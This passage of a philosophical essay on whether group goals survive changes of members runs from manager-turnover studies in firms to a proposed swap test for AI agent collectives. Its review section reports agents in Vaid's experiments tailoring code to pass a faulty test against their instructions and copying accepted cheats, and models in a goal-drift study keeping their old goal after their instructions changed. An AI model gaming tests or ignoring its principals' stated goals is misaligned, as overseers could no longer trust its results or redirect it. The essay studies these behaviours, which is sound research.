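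The share of variation explained rose from 25 to 36 per cent for the number of companies a firm acquired each year, from 65 to 72 per cent for dividends, and from 72 to 77 per cent for the return on assets. Managers also seemed to take some habits with them. If a manager's first firm held an unusual amount of cash for a firm in its position, the second firm's cash holdings departed from what was expected by about three-quarters as much, on average. The relationship almost disappeared when Bertrand and Schoar looked instead at the second firm during the three years before the manager arrived.

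If firms' practices vary with their managers, the practices depend more on particular people than a defender of group attitudes might hope. But Bertrand and Schoar say that they are not estimating a causal effect, because firms do not hire managers at random. A board that has decided to expand may look for someone who likes acquisitions, and may wait for that person to arrive before buying anything.

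The original study may also have overstated the effect of managers. In *Revisiting managerial “style”*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate it and generally found weaker effects. They then randomly assigned managers to firms where those managers had never worked, and the results were about as strong as with the real data. One likely reason is that a separate term for each manager can absorb any drift in a firm's policy that happens to last about as long as the manager's stay. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) reported manager effects on how exposed firms are to movements in the whole market. They also followed managers between firms, so their results may still reflect why a firm hired a particular manager.

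Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, separated chief executives who left for outside reasons from those whose departure was connected with the firm's own situation. An earlier version of their study, which Small (2011) introduced on a Harvard Law School forum in *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. After deaths, health problems and, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirements, they found no significant abnormal changes in asset growth, investment, borrowing or profitability. After the other departures, policy changed by an unusual amount, and it changed more when the board probably had more candidates to choose from.

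I think this comparison is the best evidence here for something like a group attitude in a large organisation. It suggests that a firm's policy usually survives the unplanned loss of its chief executive, and that large changes tend to come when the board wants them. But a board can also preserve a policy by choosing a successor who already supports it, and thousands of other employees remain when one executive dies.

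Averages can also stay stable while some groups gain and others lose, depending on the successor. Across 164 sudden deaths of chief executives and 345 other departures for outside reasons, share prices reacted worse when the departing chief executive had broader general skills than the successor. The market reaction matched later changes in the firms' operating performance. A new chief executive may take about three years to make a difference, so a firm that looks unchanged after one year may still reflect its former leader's decisions.

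### Did anyone change the group's attitude?

The studies differ most in how directly they examine a group's attitude and whether they vary it separately from the members.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Did newcomers learn from existing members? | Did the group-level state vary separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Campbell | A shared norm for individual estimates | Yes | Partly, because confederates planted the norm |
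| Weick and Gilfillan | A group's strategy for a task | Yes | Partly, because the experimenters introduced the strategies |
| Baum and colleagues | A choice made by consensus | Yes, through recorded instructions | No, only the payoffs varied |
| Jones and Olken | National growth and some policies | Not measured | No |
| Bertrand and Schoar | Firms' policies and performance | Not measured | No |
| Fee and colleagues | Changes in firms' policies | Not measured | No |

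Planting a norm in a group gives us nearly the comparison we need for the negative half of difference-making. Once the founders have left, the group contains much the same kind of people as a group without the norm, so any difference between the two groups' estimates must come from the norm. But the norm now consists of what the present members say and expect, so an individualist can use those facts to explain the difference instead.

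The anagram groups sometimes changed their policy while most of their members stayed. In one session with three-minute time-outs, members made more proposals than usual in the third, ninth and twelfth generations, and each time the group moved towards red in the next generation, although only one member in four had been replaced. But the discussion probably changed the members' own preferences as well as the group's choice, so we can't tell whether the preferences or the choice influenced the newcomers.

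A small change to the experiment could separate the two. Members could privately record their preferred colour, and the experimenter could then switch some groups from consensus to a rule that let one member decide. In some of those groups, the chosen colour would change even though nobody's preference had. Researchers could then see whether the next newcomers learned to favour the colour the group was choosing or the one most members preferred.

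## What would be a fair swap test in a collective of AI agents?

An experiment that changes a group's choice without changing its members' preferences is hard to run with people, who remember earlier rounds and influence one another. AI collectives are easier to control. A typical member is an AI agent, which is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) that is given written instructions, called a prompt, and can use tools such as email or an ordering system. Researchers can copy the agent, erase its memory, reword its prompt or run it on a different model, and then repeat the same decision hundreds of times.

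In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List suggests that we can view a group agent as a special kind of AI system whose hardware is social rather than electronic. He borrows Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for things like voting systems, which use people to carry out a computation. On this view, brains, computers and organised groups are three kinds of hardware that can realize agency. List adds that groups and AI systems both combine inputs from different sources, revise their beliefs and need some consistency as a whole, but he leaves these parallels for others to develop.

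List does not claim that several AI agents working together form a group agent. His examples of AI are mostly single systems, such as driverless cars and diagnostic devices, and he notes that researchers on multi-agent systems usually study how the agents interact and less often ask whether the whole system is an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), which builds partly on List, has a similar gap. Its examples of collective non-human agents are corporations and states, while AI systems appear as possible individual agents.

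List also contrasts groups with AI systems in a way that doesn't carry over to AI collectives. A firm's attitudes supervene on its human members, but an AI system's attitudes don't supervene on any humans, since its designers and operators only influence it causally. List therefore thinks he can argue that AI systems are distinct agents without anything like the impossibility theorem, which he and Pettit used to show that supervenience does not make group attitudes reducible. But an AI collective's attitudes do supervene on its AI agents, together with their instructions and records, so in this respect it is more like a court than a driverless car. Three AI agents voting on connected questions can face the discursive dilemma just as three judges can.

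Others have started to apply the theory of group agents to AI collectives. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that very capable AI agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, with goals distinct from those of their members. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. One of their examples is a learning system with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. Neither part aims at the reward, but Jørgensen and his colleagues prove that, in a simple version of the system, we can accurately model the two parts together as one agent that does.

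### Members, rules and records

Suppose the housing co-operative that resolved to buy its heating oil locally hands the buying to three AI agents. Each autumn they compare quotes, discuss them and vote, then a program sends the order to the winning firm. Every agent reads a shared file of the co-operative's resolutions before voting. The terms we have used for human groups apply as follows.

| Human group | AI collective |
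|---|---|
| Member | An AI agent, meaning one running copy of a model with its own prompt and its own record of the conversation |
| A member's character and abilities | Mainly the underlying model |
| A member's opinions | What the agent accepts, given its model, its prompt and what it has read |
| Aggregation rule | The program that counts the votes, or the instructions for combining the agents' answers |
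| Minute book | The shared file |
| Group goal | The target that the whole arrangement pursues, such as buying locally |
| Realizer of the goal | The particular models, prompts, votes and records that sustain the goal on a given occasion |

The agents in a collective often all run on the same model. Replacing that model changes every member at once, even if their assigned roles and shared records stay the same. Restarting one agent with the same model and prompt is a much smaller change. It resembles replacing judge C with a judge who holds the same opinions, except that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the restarted agent may vote differently.

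It is not always clear how many members a collective has. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark*, Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that many systems called multi-agent lack autonomy and social interaction. If a program asks one model the same question three times and counts the answers, we could describe this as three members voting or as one member answering three times. A collective is more like a board when its agents have different information, respond to one another and act on a joint decision. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes such a collective as an integrated unit rather than a loose aggregation.

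### Three roles of a prompt

A researcher who reports changing "the prompt" may have changed any of three things. The table gives a sentence of each kind that might appear in the co-operative's prompts.

| Sentence in the prompt | What it supplies | What we learn by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| "You think the national firm often delivers late." | One member's opinion | Whether the goal and the orders survive a change of opinion |
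| "The firm with the most votes gets the order." | The group's rule | Whether the same opinions lead to a different decision under another rule |
| "The co-operative has resolved to buy from local firms." | The record of the group's goal | Whether the orders depend on the goal |

The same result can mean opposite things in these tests. If the agents keep buying locally after one of them changes its opinion, the group's behaviour is robust, but if they still do so after the co-operative drops its resolution, the resolution probably makes no difference.

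Where a sentence appears also matters. If only one of the three agents has the sentence about the resolution in its prompt, that agent gains a belief about the co-operative, and the other two can outvote it. If the sentence is in a file that all the agents consult and can amend by voting, it works much more like an entry in a minute book.

Researchers can also reword a prompt while trying to keep its content the same, but it is easy to change the content by accident. For example, changing "You are the purchasing officer" to "You are the co-operative's thrifty purchasing officer" gives the agent a reason to prefer the cheaper firm, even though the two prompts may seem to describe the same role.

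Rewording matters because a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) considers the objection that such answers do not reflect stable beliefs. He replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that whether such systems have beliefs is largely an empirical matter. He also applies the two conditionals for difference-making to AI systems, so that a system controls its actions if they vary systematically with its goals while other things stay fixed. We can apply the same test to a collective. Its members might be sensitive to wording even though the collective is not, because a vote can cancel out individual errors.

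### When one agent gives the orders

Many AI collectives have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and decides what to do with the results. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralized systems, where one agent is the "central planner", from decentralized ones, where the agents interact as equals, and from hybrids of the two. According to *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025), current collectives commonly make decisions by "dictatorial or popular voting".

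Suppose an orchestrator directs five other agents, and only the orchestrator's prompt contains the goal of buying locally. We could replace all five, which is 83 per cent of the members, and the collective would probably keep its goal. But we would learn very little from this, because the other agents' opinions about where to buy never counted. If we edited the orchestrator's prompt instead, the goal could change at once. This collective is Pettit's degenerate kind of group agent, with the orchestrator in the role of Hobbes's spokesperson.

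Predicting the collective's behaviour would not reveal the problem. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the resulting pollution by treating each country as a single agent. The predictions had 89 per cent less error than a baseline that ignored the changes when countries adopted the median vote, but were 9 per cent worse than the baseline when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

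The difficulty comes from choosing the dictator at random, not from dictatorship itself. The model gives countries the same kind of preferences as citizens. If the same citizen always decided for a country, the country would behave like an agent with that citizen's preferences, and the single-agent model could fit it perfectly. A collective can therefore look like a single agent because one of its members controls it.

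To find out whether the goal belongs only to the orchestrator, we have to replace the orchestrator too. Its successor should run on a different model and have a prompt that doesn't mention local firms, but it should still have access to the shared file. If the successor also buys locally because of the resolution in that file, the goal does not depend on the first orchestrator. Even then, whoever holds the post may have nearly all the power, as the treasurer did when the co-operative's members were human.

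### Changing the number of agents

Adding agents can change a group's decision rule as well as its size. Two votes are a majority among three agents, but seven agents need four. If the prompts require "two votes" for an order, going from three agents to seven replaces majority rule with a rule that lets fewer than a third of the members decide. A group with an even number of agents also needs a way to break ties.

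Even if a group always decides by simple majority, its size affects how often it reaches a given decision, for example when each agent independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting for the local firm.

| | Three agents | Seven agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local firm wins if a majority must support it | 65% | 71% |
| Local firm wins if everyone must support it | 22% | 3% |

So adding four agents might change how often the collective buys locally, even though no agent has become keener on local firms. In practice, the votes are unlikely to be independent. Agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes, and *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* warns that one agent's invented "fact" can spread to others, which then reinforce it. If all the agents always voted alike, the local firm would win 60 per cent of the time whatever the size of the group, so adding agents would test very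 little.

### A test with sixteen cells

We can now design a test that changes the goal separately from its realizer. The agents vote as equals, without an orchestrator, and always decide by simple majority. The test varies four things.

| What varies | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution in the shared file | Buy as cheaply as possible | Buy from a local firm |
| Model | Model A | Model B |
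| Wording of the agents' prompts | Original | Reworded, with the same instructions |
| Number of agents | Three | Seven |

There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or cells. Ten runs of each make 160 runs in total, 80 for each goal. The two models should preferably come from different developers, since two versions of one developer's model may have learned the same habits. Each run has five steps:

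1. Start new agents that have no memory of earlier runs.
2. Put one of the two resolutions in the shared file.
3. Show the agents a quotation of £900 from a national firm and one of £1,000 from a local firm, with the local firm's first in half the runs.
4. Let the agents discuss the quotations and vote, and let the program place the order.
5. Record the votes, the order and what the shared file contained when the agents voted.

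The prices ensure that the two goals require different orders. If the local firm were also the cheapest, an order from it would fit either goal, and we couldn't tell which one the collective was pursuing. We need the final copy of the file because the agents might have rewritten the resolution during their discussion. In that case, the collective would have lost its goal rather than kept it and failed to act on it.

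Testing every combination takes more runs than changing one thing at a time, but it can reveal effects that depend on two changes together. For example, model B might follow the resolution in a group of three but lose track of it in the longer discussions of a group of seven.

### Two invented results

The figures below are invented. They show how many orders fitted the resolution that was in the file.

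| Resolution | Invented result 1 | Invented result 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy as cheaply as possible | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Buy from a local firm | 74 of 80 | 6 of 80 |

The first row is the same in both cases. A researcher who tested only the goal of buying cheaply would find that the collective's conduct fitted its goal 95 per cent of the time across two models, two wordings and two group sizes. If the researcher concluded from this that the goal was producing the behaviour whatever its realizer, the second row shows that they would be right in one case and probably wrong in the other.

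Suppose every run ended with an order to one of the two firms. In the first result, the local firm got 4 of 80 orders when the resolution was to buy cheaply and 74 of 80 when it was to buy locally. The orders tracked the goal even when the model, the wording and the number of agents changed. In the second result, the local firm got 4 orders under one resolution and 6 under the other. If those ten orders had fallen at random among the 160 runs, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in four, so the second result gives no real evidence that the resolution mattered.

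The most likely explanation of the second result is that both models prefer the cheaper firm by default. This is one of the four rival explanations of a persistent goal, namely that almost any member would have had it anyway. But we should still check the votes. If the agents voted for the local firm and the ordering program rejected any price above £950, something outside the group caused the result.

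We could also change the prices. If the agents switch to the local firm when it charges £850, they are responding to price, and the collective may well have a goal of saving money, though it did not get that goal from the resolution. If they still choose the national firm, they may just favour it by habit. Jørgensen and colleagues guard against a related mistake. Anything counts as rational if we say it is indifferent between all outcomes, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings.

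Even the first result doesn't show what the collective would do without its goal, because the swap replaces that goal with a rival. The negative conditional is about the closest situations in which the goal is absent. We can test that case by adding 80 runs in which the shared file contains no resolution about oil. If the agents buy from the national firm in 78 of those runs, the resolution to buy cheaply makes almost no difference, because they would have bought there without it. The resolution to buy locally would still make a large difference. A collective's conduct can therefore fit each of two goals when that goal is in force, even though only one of them changes what the collective does.

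The totals can also hide a weak cell. The 74 orders that fitted the local goal might consist of ten out of ten in seven cells and only four out of ten in the eighth, say the one with seven agents, model B and the reworded prompts. That would suggest the goal is unreliable under that realizer, though we would need more than ten runs in the cell to be sure. Even a perfect score isn't conclusive, because a collective that followed its goal 74 per cent of the time would still score ten out of ten about once in twenty tries.

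The first result would be good evidence that the relation between the goal and the orders is realization-insensitive, since the orders persisted through several changes in the realizer. Whether it also showed downward exclusion would depend on whether those changes count as close alternatives. Switching to another developer's model is a large change, but it is reasonable to count it if the co-operative's supplier of AI services might easily have chosen that model.

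### Adopted by the group, or copied into every prompt?

In the test so far, the researcher writes the resolution, so the agents may just be obeying an instruction. Seven agents with the same sentence in their prompts might behave the same way without any group goal.

A first control checks whether the organisation contributes anything. We put "buy from a local firm" in every agent's prompt, remove the shared file and the discussion, ask each agent separately which firm it would choose, and count the answers. If the local firm again wins in 74 of 80 runs, we can explain the orders by the agents' separate instructions, and their matching goals may be only an aggregate attitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls for similar checks before anyone claims collective intelligence, including strong baselines, equal computing budgets, and versions of the system without some of its collaborative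 structure. Equal budgets matter here because seven agents discussing a choice do far more computation than one agent that answers once.

A second control uses a discursive dilemma to make the group adopt a goal that is in nobody's prompt. Suppose the co-operative should buy locally if and only if the local firm is reliable and the co-operative can afford its price. We give the first of three agents evidence for both claims, the second evidence only that the firm is reliable, and the third evidence only that the price is affordable. If each agent accepts only what its evidence supports, two of the three will think the co-operative should not buy locally, but a majority will accept each claim.

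The program that counts the votes writes "buy from a local firm" in the shared file if it uses the premise-based procedure, and "buy as cheaply as possible" if it uses the conclusion-based one. The goal changes, but the agents' models, instructions and evidence don't, because every prompt stays the same word for word. With seven agents, the same contrast arises if three get evidence for both claims, two get evidence only for the first and two get evidence only for the second. Each claim then has five supporters, but only three agents support buying locally.

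We then ask the agents to place the order. If they buy from whichever firm the resolution favours, we can't explain the difference in what they buy by what they thought about the claims beforehand. Next, we replace them all with new agents that have seen none of the evidence but can read the file. If the new agents also follow the resolution, the goal has outlasted the members who adopted it and still guides what the group does.

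A copied goal and an adopted one also respond differently to small changes. If seven agents have the goal in their prompts and we delete it from three, the other four can still outvote them, so changing the orders reliably means editing at least four prompts. If the group adopted the goal by a vote, it can repeal it by another vote, and that single new entry in the file should change how all seven agents behave.

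As an individualist will point out, the adopted goal still has to reach each agent, because every agent reads the file before it votes. This fits Sylvan's suggestion that a group's belief might consist in its members accepting it. The control rules out a narrower explanation, that each agent bought locally because it already had an instruction or opinion in favour of doing so. As Jørgensen and colleagues' framework makes explicit, researchers can change the group's goal only by changing something about the agents or their records, so the change may also alter the members directly. Asking each agent privately, before and after the resolution, which firm it would choose on its own would help show whether this has happened.

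## What have experiments that change the models, prompts or number of agents found?

Researchers have swapped the models in AI collectives, reworded their prompts and added hundreds of agents, but no experiment described here changes both a collective's members and a goal it has adopted. Most keep the task fixed and measure how well the agents do it, or whether they stick to a habit or convention. A collective can perform steadily or keep the same convention without having a goal of its own, so these results are only indirect evidence about goals. They are stronger evidence about shared records, because several researchers changed what the agents could read while keeping the agents the same.

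### One entry in the shared record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code expected a wrong answer, so no correct solution could pass them all. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

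Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their earlier submissions, and a program marked any code that passed the tests as "accepted". Of the agents who could see an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who could see only honest work.

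Those entries came from live teammates, so the teams where somebody cheated may have differed in other ways, such as the problem they were working on. A later experiment removed this doubt by controlling how many accepted cheats the file contained.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
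| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

In each row, the model and its instructions stay the same while the record changes.

The effect of the record also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If a firm replaced a team of Luna agents with Claude agents and left the file unchanged, the cheating would probably stop.

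An accepted cheat might give agents permission to cheat, or it might just show them how. Vaid tested this by changing only the label on the same code. Agents copied a cheat much more often when it was labelled "accepted", and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so permission matters. Seeing the method seems to matter too, because most agents still copied the cheat despite the reversal, and when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one cheated anyway.

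Neither explanation requires the team to have adopted cheating as a goal. The only official policy was the rule against cheating, which appeared in every agent's instructions throughout. The rule ended up still in force but no longer guiding most of the Luna agents, like the co-operative's forgotten resolution to buy local oil.

One sentence in the prompt also made a large difference. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated, although the record was empty. That sentence supplies the group's rule, rather than a member's opinion or the group's goal (the other two things a prompt can supply), and it doesn't ask anyone to cheat.

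### New agents with an old record

Vaid tested whether the habit of cheating would outlast the agent that had acquired it by giving agents a second problem and an empty file. When the same agent continued in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32 per cent after seeing an empty file. When a new agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 per cent. With 168 agents in each condition, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in six. So the habit largely disappeared when a new agent took over, at least when that agent received notes and not the code itself.

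Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines what newcomers receive. Liu built 56 small games with hidden rules and had agents play each game eight times, from a different starting position each time. In one condition, a single agent played all eight times and remembered everything. In the others, a new agent running on the same model took over after each attempt. The table shows the average scores of one OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the last four attempts, on the ten games where handing over lowered its scores most.

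| Who plays, and what they know | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| One agent that remembers every attempt | 4.24 |
| A new agent each time, with the full record | 4.29 |
| A new agent each time, with a 300-character note based on the full record | 3.47 |
| A new agent each time, with a 300-character note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |

Across all 56 games, each of the six models Liu tested did worse as a chain of agents passing on notes than as one continuous agent. For four of the six, a chain of eight agents learned about as much as a single agent learned in four attempts, and the other two did somewhat worse. Most of the drop in performance occurred because each note was written from the previous one, rather than because the notes were short. Replacing the agent did not reduce performance if its successor could read everything.

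Liu also checked the notes against each game's rules. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note also stated it correctly 89 per cent of the time. If that rate held at every step and nobody rediscovered a lost rule, about 44 per cent of the correct rules in the first note would still be in the eighth (0.89 to the power of seven). Small losses at each replacement also added up in the example of the exaggerated estimates of moving light. But an AI collective can avoid this by giving every newcomer the original record, which few human groups could do.

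These results are about knowledge, since the agents had to discover the goal of each game but never had to choose a goal or keep to one when something else looked more attractive. The newcomers were also copies of the agents they replaced, so this was a mild form of member substitution.

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, made a larger change by switching to a different model partway through a series of tasks, such as buying several products that had to work together within a budget. The new model received the full history of the old one's reasoning and actions, and tended to adopt its habits. Choi and colleagues measured how far the new model moved from its own usual behaviour towards the old model's. For example, if the old model usually types 12 words into a shop's search box and the new one usually types 4, but types 10 after taking over, it has moved 6 words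 out of a possible 8, a shift of 0.75.

One pair was a large and a small version of Qwen3.5. In the shopping tasks, the large version normally mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the small one. After inheriting the small version's history, it mentioned the budget barely more often than the small version did. The small version also picked up habits from the large version's history, and the newcomer's success rate changed along with its habits.

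| Takeover | Tasks completed with the full history | Tasks completed with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Large version takes over from small | 23.7% | 29.9% |
| Small version takes over from large | 28.6% | 14.7% |

Summaries made the newcomer less likely to adopt its predecessor's habits, which helped the large version but hurt the small one. The summaries may also have hurt the small version by leaving out useful information.

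This complicates any swap test in which the new agents can read their predecessors' work. If a collective behaves the same way after a change of model, the new members may be following its goal or imitating how the previous members worked. Choi and colleagues studied one agent at a time, but a team that shares its transcripts could have the same problem. The test of the oil-buying co-operative reduces this risk by starting each run with agents that can read the resolution but not earlier discussions.

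### Changing the goal of a single agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, came closer to separating a goal from whoever pursues it. They asked an agent to manage a fictional hedge fund's investments, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. No investment served both goals. They measured "drift" on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent that invests its whole budget, drift is the share of the money in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

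In the first experiment, the agent's goal was profit, but news and messages from stakeholders pushed it towards cutting emissions. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini drifted little or not at all from the goal. Menon and colleagues then let each of the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

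In the runs that kept drifting, the official goal stayed the same, but the fund continued to act against it after the model was changed. Someone who looked only at the investments might have concluded that the fund had a lasting goal of cutting emissions.

In the second experiment, Menon and colleagues kept the same model but changed its goal. After 15 steps of pursuing profit, they edited the original instructions to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before it acts. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. By that point, the stated goal made little difference to these two models' behavior, and the record of their earlier trades probably mattered more. But nothing in the conversation announced the change, so they may not have detected it.

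A third experiment changed both the goal and the model in a single run. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to minimise emissions until it passed a certain threshold and then to maximise profit. Ten steps after the goal changed, another model took over. When the emissions phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others recognised the new goal and spent new money on profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks the fund already owned. A collective might likewise follow a new goal in its new decisions while its old decisions continue to have effects, so an experimenter should record both.

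Together, the three experiments include every combination of an old or new model with an old or new goal. But they also differed in their instructions and number of steps, so we can't treat them as four conditions of a single experiment. Each run had only one agent at a time, so no group had to adopt the goal, and no vote could correct a member that drifted.

### Conventions in populations of agents

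The best-known experiments on whole populations concern conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could usually see its last five games, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger population.

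When 24 agents chose among ten letters, populations of all four models settled on a single letter, three of them within about 15 games per agent. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. When only Q and M were available, agents showed no clear preference at first, but all 40 populations of Llama 3 agents settled on M. Interaction therefore produced a preference that testing agents individually would not have revealed.

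Ashery and colleagues then started populations with all agents already using Q or all already using M, and added committed agents that always chose the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | To overturn Q | To overturn M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 6 of 48 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 | None | 10 of 24 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
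| Llama 2 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 24 (67%) |

The Llama 3 populations were larger and their agents remembered only three games, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. But the stability of a convention depended on both the model and the convention itself. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure, but it took ten committed agents to make them abandon M. The other seven combinations of model and letter were stable without outside pressure.

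This crossed test combines each model with each convention. A researcher who studied only M would have found it stable in all four models and missed the collapse of Q among the Llama 3.1 agents.

The agents converged on a letter, but each was playing for its own points, and the population as a whole had no goal. In List's terms, the shared letter was therefore not a corporate attitude. It may not even have been a common attitude, because the agents didn't know the population existed and so couldn't have beliefs about what everyone in it believed. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that agents may behave alike without expecting anything of one another, so researchers must measure expectations as well as behaviour to tell whether a population has a social norm.

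Critics have also suggested that the models might know the naming game from their training data, which would make it trivial that they settle on a letter. The members would then have behaved this way in any group. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this overlooks the collective biases and the tipping points. Ashery and colleagues had also reworded the prompt in two ways and replaced the letters with random strings, and populations still favoured particular names. Knowing how the game usually ends would not help an agent decide which meaningless string to prefer, although it might help explain why the agents coordinate so easily.

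Results from later experiments were less uniform. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) varied the agents' memory and the network connecting them. Half of the populations were down to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority had a single convention after 400. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that adding agents to a coordination game can strengthen the model's individual bias, override it or create a new one, and that the pattern differs between models. Above a certain size, populations behave much more predictably. Comparing three agents with seven could therefore miss changes that appear only in larger groups.

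In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early study of turnover, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game in which they could give resources to one another. In each of ten generations, the researchers replaced the less successful half of the population. The survivors advised the newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. With the same replacement procedure, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o, and did not reliably rise among those running on Gemini 1.5.

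We can't tell from this how much the survivors' advice mattered, because newcomers might have shifted towards cooperation or away from it whenever they wrote a strategy, whoever had survived. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) controls for this with a neutral condition, without selection, which shows how strategies drift by themselves. A study of whether newcomers adopt a collective's goal would need a similar control.

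### More agents and mixed teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues' *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), from Google and MIT, is the largest study of how organisation affects performance. It compared 260 configurations, combining nine models from three developers, six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. One way used a single agent. In the other four, several agents worked separately, debated as equals, reported to an orchestrator, or both debated and reported to an orchestrator. The tools, prompts and total computation stayed the same.

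On average, using several agents instead of one lowered performance by 0.3 per cent, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator scored 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.35 for a single agent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, several agents working separately scored 0.17, compared with 0.57 for a single agent.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine for two of Google's models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at a smaller size. Because total computation was fixed, each agent in a larger team could do less thinking. The comparison is a fair test of efficiency, but it doesn't isolate the effect of team size. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, size alone had almost no effect. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and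 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

Kim and colleagues tested some teams that combined strong and weak models from the same developer. When these teams had an orchestrator, they did better with strong subordinates than with a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator and strong subordinates scored 0.42 on a web-search task, compared with 0.32 when every agent was strong. So the orchestrator need not be among the members who matter most for performance, even if only its prompt contains the goal.

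A team's performance can also stay steady while the way it works changes. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put three different models together in a game as a warrior, a forager and a miner. It compared each of six mixed teams with the average for the same models when each played with copies of itself. Five teams had total scores within 0.8 percentage points of that average. But all six scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 points on average, and most made up for it on tasks that needed less coordination.

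None of these studies varied the goal. Each benchmark defined success, and every team worked towards it. If a team scores equally well with two different models, both versions of the team can do the task, but we don't know what either would have done with a different goal.

### How different are the models?

Replacing one model with another is a weak test if both would have done the same thing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which excludes agreement that arises because both know the right answer. The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer, for models built on the same base, and for more accurate models. Choosing models from different developers therefore helps, but two highly accurate models may still share many mistakes.

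*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined how this affects teams of 3 to 30 agents. If the answers of every pair of agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents are equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) fully independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. On one set of hard questions, the correlation was 0.85 in teams from one model family and 0.54 in teams that mixed three families. The table applies the formula to the two group sizes in the co-operative's test.

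| | Three agents | Seven agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (ρ = 0.85) | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| Three families (ρ = 0.54) | 1.44 | 1.65 | 1.85 |

If the agents choosing an oil supplier were as alike as the agents in the first row, increasing their number from three to seven would add the equivalent of only 0.04 independent members, so the change would be a very easy test of whether the collective keeps its goal.

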